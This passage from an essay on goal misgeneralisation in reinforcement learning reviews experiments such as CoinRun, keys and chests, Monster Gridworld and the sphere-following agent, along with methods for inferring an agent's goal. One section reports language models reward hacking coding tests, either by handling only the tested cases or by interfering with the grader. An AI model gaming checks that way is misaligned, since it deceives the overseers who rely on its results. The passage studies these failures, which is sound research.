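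Step penalties can also cause an agent to learn the wrong behavior when the best policy is the intended one. In *Island Navigation*, one of the gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into the water, which ends the episode. The visible and hidden functions agree, and reaching the goal earns far more than drowning. But in the experiments by Çağatan and Zhao, the three smaller models learned to head for the water. They lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering without finding the goal, so training reinforced drowning. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal. The smaller models' behavior was a failure of training, since an agent that earned the maximum reward would have done what the designers wanted. In the invented coin example, by contrast, more successful training would make the agent more likely to die.

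Discounting can change which outcome is best. Suppose an agent can take a prize of 2 after 10 steps or a prize of 10 after 200 steps, and either choice ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the smaller prize is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.81, and the larger one 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.34, so the agent does better by taking the smaller prize, even though someone reading the code would expect it to take the larger one. Experimenters may not notice this if they report undiscounted scores. In the 2017 gridworld experiments, for example, the environments used no discounting, but the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 to aid training.

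A time limit has a similar effect. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hopping robot that could tell how much time remained. It learned to jump forward and fall at the end of the episode, which gained it a little extra distance but left it on the ground. An experimenter who tested it in longer episodes might conclude that it had lost the ability to hop, when training had rewarded the fall.

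The way an algorithm treats the time limit matters as well. Pardo and colleagues placed a reward of 50 in one corner of a small grid and 20 in the opposite corner, charged 1 point per move and ended each episode after three steps. They trained three agents on this reward:

- A standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even if it did not have time to get there.
- An agent that knew the remaining time stayed where it was when neither goal was within reach.
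- An agent whose algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption, and so counted the rewards that might have followed, headed for the larger reward.

The reward code was the same in all three cases, so reading it would not have been enough to predict the behaviour.

Faults in the simulator are another possible cause, because a coded reward takes its inputs from the simulated state. If a bug registers contact with the coin whenever the character stands on the other side of a wall from it, a correct reward function will reward an event that did not happen. A programmer who checked only the reward function would not find the bug.

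Knox and colleagues therefore treat the termination conditions, discount factor and time-step length as parts of the problem specification, along with the reward function. They consider it a warning sign when a publication omits any of them. The same standard should apply to the argument by elimination, because inspecting the reward function alone does not show that the objective was right.

### Using the score to tell the failures apart

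When an agent misbehaves, Langosco and colleagues use a simple test based on its score on the coded reward. A high score points to an outer failure and a low score to an inner one. The score has to be judged against what the intended behaviour would earn in the same situation. In the invented example, the agent that dies at once has a negative score, but reaching the coin would score even lower, so the fault lies with the reward.

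In CoastRunners, the circling boat scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, which points to an outer failure. The CoinRun agent that ran past a displaced coin got 0 when it could have got 10, which points to an inner failure, provided that the agent had learned the task and was still competent.

The keys and chests experiment is less clear, because whether the score shows a failure depends on the episode and on whether the experimenters discount the reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. If it then opens the remaining chests, it earns the full undiscounted reward, but the delay lowers its discounted return. In some episodes the agent also tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the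 top of the screen and never opened the remaining chests, which lowers both totals.

The test can also mislead if the designers wrote the reward with only the training situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that this is common. Designers check that a reward produces the right behaviour in the scenarios they have thought of, but it may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. They suggest treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context in which it was written. Unwanted behaviour caused by such a reward can look just like goal misgeneralisation. Running the reward code on the new situation will usually distinguish the two, but not if the designers never decided what they wanted there, as with the red line and the yellow gem in the maze experiment.

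A low score shows that the agent failed to do what the code rewards, but not that the reward was correct. The designers may have written the wrong reward, and the agent may have learned a goal that matches neither that reward nor the designers' intent. Experimenters therefore need separate reasons to believe that the reward matches the intended goal.

### Programming tasks graded by automatic tests

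Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming and mathematics, with programmatic rewards that a computer assigns by checking the model's answers. For a programming task, the check is often a set of tests that run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output.

The goal is usually a program that works for any input a user might supply, but the tests cover only some of those inputs. A submission can therefore pass without solving the task, either by handling only the tested cases or by interfering with the checking process. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were engaging in *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. Çağatan and Zhao attribute both these cases and the failures in their gridworlds to optimising a measure that only partly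 captures the objective. They note that researchers have mostly discovered these cases after the fact, in models that are too expensive or too restricted to retrain for an experiment.

A model that passes the tests without solving the task scores highly, so this counts as an outer failure under the score test. But the failure can't be detected from the score, because a genuine solution would receive the same one. The gridworlds have a hidden performance function to detect such failures. For a programming task, someone has to read the program or run it on tests not used in training. Some models also reason about how the grader works, which complicates the diagnosis.

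Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. If they require a detail that the task description omits, a correct program without that detail will fail. An experimenter who trusted the tests might then conclude that a capable model with a low score had learned the wrong goal, when the fault was in the tests.

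## Telling a wrong goal from lost ability or unfinished training

An agent trained on a correct reward can score badly in a test without having learned a wrong goal. It may never have learned the task, or it may have lost its competence when the situation changed. A wrong goal needs a different remedy from either of these. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts where its actions will lead and one that estimates the reward for each predicted outcome. Better predictions would probably help an agent that acts incompetently in new situations. But if the reward estimates favour the wrong outcome, better predictions could do harm by helping the agent plan for that outcome more competently.

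### What unfinished training looks like

Researchers can ask which goal an agent learned only after it has learned to do the task. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) studies a task that is hard to learn by trial and error. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in a repeating order. The order changes from episode to episode, and nothing in the landscape reveals it. The code gives +1 for entering the correct next sphere, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for re-entering the last one. The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1.

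The correct order also counts in reverse, so an agent that picks an order of n spheres at random is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. During training, a scripted partner called the expert bot visits the spheres in a correct order, and the agent can learn the order by following it. The bot is visible only part of the time.

The team also trained agents without an expert, without memory, or without an extra training signal for tracking the expert's position. None solved the task even partially. A low test score from one of these agents would not be evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent also scored badly in training.

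A half-trained agent can be more misleading, because it may already behave as if it had a goal. The team measured how much an agent gained from the expert with a formula that combines three of its scores:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

CT stands for cultural transmission, and E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout the episode, A_half is its score with the expert present for only the first half, and A_solo is its score alone. An agent that can only follow has an A_full of about E, an A_half of about E/2 and an A_solo of about 0, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the order has a CT near 1. An agent that does as well alone as with the expert has a CT near 0.

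In a simple version with four spheres on flat ground, CT rose to 0.75 and then approached 1. With more training on the same task, it fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order without the expert, by testing spheres itself. Researchers who stopped training when CT reached 0.75 might have concluded that the agent's goal was to follow the expert.

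Experimenters can reduce this risk by training until the reward stops rising. In one of their gridworlds, Shah and colleagues trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had converged. A plateau doesn't prove that training is complete, though, because an agent can settle on a mediocre strategy when a better one is hard to discover.

The training levels also need to vary. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that algorithms otherwise tend to memorise simple sequences of actions, which stop working when the environment changes. They trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

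An agent can score almost perfectly in training and still have the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training sets that contain a few *distinguishing levels*, where pursuing the proxy goal can earn clearly less than pursuing the intended one. Suppose the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, which an experimenter could easily put down to ordinary imperfection.

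Unfinished training and a wrong goal can both contribute to the same failure. In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which usually lies on a dish. Training for substantially longer made the mouse slightly more likely to go for the cheese when it was away from the dish. Some of the failure was therefore due to insufficient training, but more training did not eliminate it.

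### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Both published definitions cover an agent that acts purposefully but scores badly in the test. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful if the pursuit of some goal explains it better than a fixed set of reactions to what the agent observes.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal. They judge this by how quickly someone could tune the agent to do the task well, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a little more training or, for a language model, a different prompt.

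Their simplest example is an invented assistant that books flights. It scores each flight on cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a learned weight for each. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which fit her past choices equally well, and it then books her an expensive night flight. Anyone could correct the three weights directly, so the assistant is capable of booking what she wants, and its mistake counts as goal misgeneralisation. If she had wanted as few daytime flights as possible, the failure would have been one of capability, because the assistant has no feature for daytime flights and no setting of the weights would have worked.

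The added condition excludes agents that act purposefully towards the wrong thing because they can't achieve the intended goal. Experimenters can observe low reward and purposeful behaviour in the test, but they may have to train the agent further to show that it could have achieved the intended goal.

### Counting the outcomes in CoinRun

CoinRun allows a simple count. Koch and colleagues tested agents on levels with randomly placed coins and recorded two kinds of failure:

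- In a *failure of capability*, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- In a *failure of objective*, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end.

An agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the end, so each failure of objective is also evidence of competence. But the count can miss wrong goals, because an agent that runs past the coin and then falls into a pit counts as a failure of capability.

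The two counts also affect each other. Suppose an agent plays 100 levels, dies in 10, misses the coin in 60 and gets it in 30. A second agent dies in 40, misses the coin in 40 and gets it in 20. The second agent has fewer failures of objective only because it dies more often. Both agents miss the coin in two thirds of the levels they survive.

In some experiments, Koch and colleagues also placed some of the coins randomly during training. Failures of objective became rarer, but adamShimi noticed that failures of capability became more common, in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). The commenter suggested that these agents had learned that the task involved more than running right, but had not become good enough to do it.

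In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training levels and objective failures on the levels with moved coins. The training-level measurement tests whether the agent learned the task. It is less direct evidence that the agent stayed competent on the test levels, but the agent's runs to the end of those levels also suggest that it did.

#### The invisible coin

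Some agents pick up the coin by accident because it lies on their way to the end. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues used a baseline in which the agent can touch the coin but can't see it, so it can only reach the coin by chance. An agent that ignores coins should miss a visible coin as often as an invisible one.

The agent missed the visible coin less often than the baseline, even when training had never moved the coin. The most likely explanation is that seeing the coin affected its movements. It had seen a coin at the end of every successful training run, so it may have learned a weak tendency to approach coins, which its stronger tendency to go right usually overrode. This fits jbkjr and Langosco's inconclusive results from examining a published CoinRun network, which seemed to respond to the coin in a way they could not identify.

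In the replication by Shah and colleagues, by contrast, hiding the coin made almost no difference, perhaps because they used a different algorithm or because their network had memory. Their result supports the simple description that the agent heads for the end and ignores the coin. The result from Langosco and colleagues suggests that the agent mostly heads for the end but is slightly drawn to the coin. The agent kept its skills in both experiments, so neither result points to a loss of ability.

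### Keys, chests and what counts as a low reward

The keys and chests experiment raises a different problem, because the agent's test reward may not be low. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse ratio. When the agent collected the surplus keys and then opened every chest, only its discounted return fell.

That loss would be small. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so if collecting surplus keys delays the last chest by 50 steps, the reward for that chest is worth 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, of what it would otherwise have been. The delay does not affect the chests the agent has already opened, so the percentage loss over the whole episode is even smaller, and the test reward could hardly be called low.

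Yet Langosco and colleagues report that the average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. Useless detours can't explain this drop in undiscounted reward if the agent still succeeds completely afterwards. Episodes in which the agent chased the keys displayed in its inventory could explain part of it, because those keys are only pictures in the corner of the screen and can't be collected. This behaviour fits a goal of collecting keys, but it also shows that the agent lacks the ability to tell a real key from a displayed one.

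It is also unclear how to describe the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The same commenter, adamShimi, proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent went on to open every chest when the inventory did not distract it. If it did open them all, those episodes would count as goal misgeneralisation only if the delay in opening the chests is treated as a serious failure.

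Comparing training and test reward can also mislead if the maximum reward differs between them. In a maze with keys and chests, whichever is scarcer limits the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by using 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels, so the agent can open at most three chests in either. The distinguishing levels may still be harder because chests are scarcer, and some of the test levels are unsolvable. The researchers therefore take the score of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the highest return to expect.

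Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define *regret* as the difference between an agent's return on a level and the best possible policy's return there. This gives "low reward" a clearer meaning, although experimenters still have to decide how much regret counts as failure. To identify a wrong goal, they check that an agent with a low return on distinguishing levels gets a high return on ordinary levels and would score highly on the proxy goal where the two goals differ. The first check shows that training succeeded, and the second shows that the agent still acts competently where the goals differ.

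### Monster Gridworld

In an earlier experiment, Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues used agents trained under the test conditions as a baseline. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns +1 for each apple it collects and −1 each time a monster catches it. The grid starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. If a monster runs into an agent that carries a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. Shields earn no reward, so the best policy is to collect them while monsters remain and to concentrate on apples afterwards.

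One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, another on 100 steps and a third on 200, and all of them were then tested for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent that moved at random.

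The comparison with random movement serves the same purpose as the invisible coin. An agent moving at random picks up some shields by accident, but the agents trained on short episodes collected more. They had also kept the skills they needed, since they could still gather apples and had just got rid of the monsters. Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, because their performance had converged. The agents trained on longer episodes did better because they had seen grids without monsters in training.

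The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting apples as well as shields, so their test reward was low only compared with that of the other agents. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them, and place these agents somewhere in the middle. The experiment is still good evidence of a wrong goal, because it shows what a competent agent with the intended priorities would have done in the same grid.

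### The sphere-visiting agent

The agent that learned to follow an expert around the spheres shows more clearly how a wrong goal differs from a loss of ability. Shah and colleagues took the team's fully trained agent and changed its situation in two ways.

First, they flipped its observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Then they restored its normal observations and replaced the expert with an *anti-expert*, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert skilfully past obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1 in total.

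The agent's observations include its past reward, so it had enough information to notice that something was wrong. Shah and colleagues say it should ideally have followed the anti-expert to the first two spheres, observed the penalty and begun to explore. They count its behaviour as goal misgeneralisation because it learned the goal of following its partner.

#### Where the two definitions disagree

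The behaviour clearly meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent's reward is low and it moves with an obvious purpose. It is less clear whether the behaviour meets Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agent would have to work out the order of the spheres by itself to do well beside an anti-expert, and the Cultural General Intelligence Team found that this agent can't solve the task when no bot is present.

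The simpler agent described above learned to find the order alone, but only after its dependence on the expert had peaked. The team made the final agent's tasks harder as it improved, partly to keep it learning from the expert, and CT stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85 during its training. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to discover an unknown order. The agent observes the penalties but may not be able to use them.

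Training the agent a little longer without a partner would help settle the question. If it soon learned to explore, it would have been capable of the intended goal, and both definitions would apply. If it learned no faster than a new agent, this would be a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' own definition, even if the agent had looked purposeful. But the comparison is lenient, because agents trained without an expert made no progress, so almost any improvement would seem fast.

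Some of the difficulty comes from treating the choice of a goal as separate from ability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and use a learned estimator to reject bad ones. To judge a target, such an agent has to understand whether and how it can reach that target, which is itself an ability. A better estimator can therefore reduce failures of both goal choice and ability. The sphere-visiting agent may similarly follow a bad guide because it lacks the skill to find a better route.

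### Experiments built to fail

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. Hubinger had also worried that such demonstrations could be trivial. Koch and colleagues accept that expecting an agent to learn a distinction missing from its training may seem unreasonable, but they regard the missing distinction as the central problem because complex environments are also likely to contain reliable proxies.

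The sphere-visiting agent partly answers the objection, because its makers wanted an agent that could learn from others within a single episode and were not trying to produce a failure. In their tests, a bot showed the correct path for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following the bot. When a bot showed an incorrect path and then disappeared, the agent continued along that path alone. Shah and colleagues learned of the case from Ed Hughes, one of the researchers who built the agent, and describe it as found "in the wild".

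Still, the team trained the agent to copy, even though they rewarded it only for visiting the spheres in the right order. They also treated faithful copying as a success. Over 1,000 trials with correct demonstrations, every full circuit the agent completed went in the same direction as the expert's. It is not very surprising that such an agent would also copy a bad guide. The case shows that a wrong goal can appear in an experiment with another purpose, but it is weaker evidence that one would appear where nobody had encouraged the behaviour.

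One sound example or a mathematical argument is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward and successful training guarantee the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an intended goal and a second goal that have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones in some new situation. An agent that is highly capable at the second goal everywhere will look perfect in training and then fail at the intended goal in the new situation, without losing any ability. The proof assumes that training may produce any sufficiently capable agent, so it shows that such an agent is possible but not that training would tend to produce it.

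To find out how common the failure is, researchers would need to test agents they had not selected for failing. The experiments with CoinRun, keys and chests, Monster Gridworld and the spheres date from 2022 or slightly earlier and used agents trained for a single game or task, so they don't show how often other systems fail this way. Shah and colleagues suggest varying features in the test that stayed fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, researchers could change the coin's position, the coin's colour, the background or the shape of the end wall, and count how many of these changes led a still-competent agent to pursue something else.

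## Inferring which goal the agent has learned

A coded reward can show that an agent is not pursuing the intended goal. If the CoinRun agent runs past a coin it could have collected, it scores 0, so "collect the coin" is a poor description of what it does. But the score doesn't identify the goal the agent pursues instead. "Move right", "reach the end wall" and "go where the coin used to be" all fit the same run. To satisfy the fourth premise of the argument by elimination, experimenters must name a goal that explains the behaviour, so they need a way to choose among these candidates.

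### Equivalent goals and untested ones

Researchers call the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. The researcher observes the behaviour, assumes that it is the best possible for some reward, and looks for that reward. There is never just one answer. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons:

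- A reward that is the same in every state makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does.
- Changing the units of a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
- Two rewards that really differ may still call for the same behaviour in the situations the researcher has observed.

They call the first two *representational unidentifiability* and the third *experimental unidentifiability*.

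Two rewards are *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same policies optimal in every environment that has the same states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In this setting the agent never stops acting, so adding c to the reward for every state adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant can change the ranking in games whose episodes can end early. In the invented platform game with a hazard beside the start, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step changed the best policy from dying immediately to fetching the coin.

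No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes might behave in any way. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant, so a separate test is needed to tell whether the agent has any goal.

Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that matters in CoinRun, and researchers can reduce it by choosing new environments. Each candidate goal predicts what the agent will do in each kind of level:

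| Candidate goal | Ordinary training level | Coin moved | Coin moved and end wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |

Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward, up to behavioural equivalence, if the researcher can freely choose how actions change the state and the agent behaves optimally in every environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists optimal behaviour among the result's strong assumptions, along with full observability and perfect generalisation to new environments. The CoinRun agent sometimes dies or gets stuck in unfamiliar levels,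 so these assumptions don't all hold for it. Experiments like those in the table can still count against a candidate goal, but they can't guarantee that the remaining one is correct.

Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity to the one in the agent's own training levels. They consider it enough for their argument to show that one plausible proxy goal exists.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer a way to judge whether to attribute a goal to a system at all. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple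 as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

Their method compares the two kinds of explanation numerically:

1. Treat the system as a *device*, which maps what it observes directly to an action. In their gridworld, a device chooses its move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell there are 24 possible combinations, and so 4²⁴ different devices.
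2. Treat the system as an *agent*, which has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate how probable the observed path is under each device, and average the results using a prior weight for each device. Do the same for the goals. The two averages are the *device mixture* and the *agent mixture*.
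4. Apply Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds that the system is an agent or a device.

In symbols, with τ for the observed path, R for a possible goal, d for a device and η for the prior weights:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over all devices d

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Suppose a system takes ten steps straight to a square, and at each step only one move was best for getting there. An agent with that goal takes this path with probability 1/11, averaged over ε. If there are 400 possible goal squares with equal prior weights, this goal alone contributes 1/4,400 to the path's probability under the agent mixture. A device that picks one of four moves at random takes the path with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. The path is therefore more than 200 times as probable under the agent mixture as under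 random movement.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to make their definition of goal misgeneralisation precise. They count an agent's behaviour as purposeful if, on average, its paths are more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They then infer the goal from

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

which says that a goal's probability after the observation is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the path.

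To check the definition, they generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld:

- In the *in-distribution* case, the path leads to a goal in its usual place.
- In the *goal misgeneralisation* case, the path leads to the usual place although the goal has moved.
- In the *capability failure* case, the system moves at random for up to 50 steps, unless it comes across a route it has memorised and follows it to the goal.
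- In the *robust* case, the path leads to the goal wherever it is.

The results are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Published probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
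| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralisation, the difference is 15.9, so with natural logarithms the path is e¹⁵·⁹, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in favour of the device mixture, so the probability that the system is an agent is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. The published figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if Langosco and colleagues rounded their values to 72 and 69.

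The method classifies both the robust and the misgeneralising paths as the work of an agent, and only the reward shows which is a failure. The test used scripted paths rather than trained agents, so although it shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, it is not evidence about what training produces.

The inferred goal depends on the prior. If two goals make the observed path equally probable, observing that path doesn't change the odds between them. A researcher who initially thinks "collect the coin" is twice as likely as "reach the end wall" will still think so after watching the agent on any number of ordinary training levels. A goal not on the list has a prior of zero, so the method can never select it. In the gridworld, every goal was to reach a particular square, which suited paths scripted to end at one. A list of that kind can't include "move right", which doesn't specify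 a square, and nobody has a complete list of goals for CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They propose likely goals for their trained agents by hand.

### The permeable wall in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stayed there or come back, so the result suggests that this agent had learned to move right.

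One weakness of this evidence is that the level ended in training when the character touched the coin next to the wall, so an agent that had learned to head for the wall would have had no chance to learn to stop there. The behaviour also fits a simple habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles, and a system with only that habit is closer to a device than to an agent with a goal.

The researchers also examined what the agent's network had learned about value. The training algorithm uses two components that share image-processing layers. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and these estimates help determine which of the actor's choices are reinforced. If the critic had learned that reward comes from the coin, its estimate should change when the coin is removed from the image.

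Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the actor then ran straight past this point.

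Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, "move right" and "move to the wall". They add that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

It is debatable whether the critic's proxy is a goal, since the critic only makes predictions. In training, its high estimate beside the wall was correct because the character was about to touch the coin. It erred by making the same prediction when the coin was somewhere else. Still, a researcher who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall and been wrong all 114 times. Examining a network's internals does not necessarily give a better account of its goal than observing its behavior.

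### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

A single goal may also be too simple a description of what an agent has learned. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right corner. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

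They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the corner region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted at some point, which they call the *decision square*. They then tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three measurements:

- the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
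- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A statistical model using these measurements correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The model made over a third fewer errors. Greater distances made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's behavior even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An ideal planner would generally need to consider only the steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby prompts the mouse to pursue it, and conclude that the network has several goals whose influence depends on the context.

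The same data fit a single goal that combines the two, such as reaching the corner while giving some weight to nearby cheese. The predictions are the same whether we call this two goals or one trade-off. But the high baseline is evidence against describing this network as simply going to the corner, since it reached the cheese in most mazes where it had a choice. Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents with changing goals by including a small probability of switching at each step, but Langosco and colleagues left this out of their gridworld test.

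### Testing preferences between pairs of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured many preferences in many agents instead of testing one proposed proxy. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.1.

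The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). One agent trained on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. The researchers then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the red and black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue in the same way, through separate colour channels. The main analysis covered these 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage. Another 190 agents also had a worthless distractor object in at least some of their training.

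For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any. The main agents had seen only one object at a time during training, so they had no practice in choosing between two.

#### Whether the choices are consistent

The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the predicted chance that the agent picks A over B is

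P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

The agent should choose an object over one that scores 100 points lower 64 per cent of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the agent should choose A over C 76 per cent of the time. Such scores could not describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in an average of 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties, across all 298 agents, including those trained with distractors. The predictions would not have been this accurate if the agents had acted erratically outside their training.

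An agent can consistently prefer one object over another without being wrong. An agent trained on a red cross has an intended choice only in the 23 pairs that include a red cross. In the other 253, the reward code would reward neither object, so neither choice is right or wrong. The experiment is therefore mainly about how goals generalise, and only some of the tests could reveal goal misgeneralisation.

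#### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young relate the general pattern to earlier findings that the type of image-processing network these agents use tends to favour shape.

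Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents, even though the second stage gave no reward for the first object.

If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger in the second stage, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such stages could change the final preferences considerably.

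These results complicate the argument by elimination. An experimenter who inspects only the reward from the last stage of training could conclude that that reward had nothing to do with the agent's preference for blue. But an earlier reward for reaching blue objects may have produced the preference. The first premise therefore has to cover every reward used in training.

#### Predicting preferences from training

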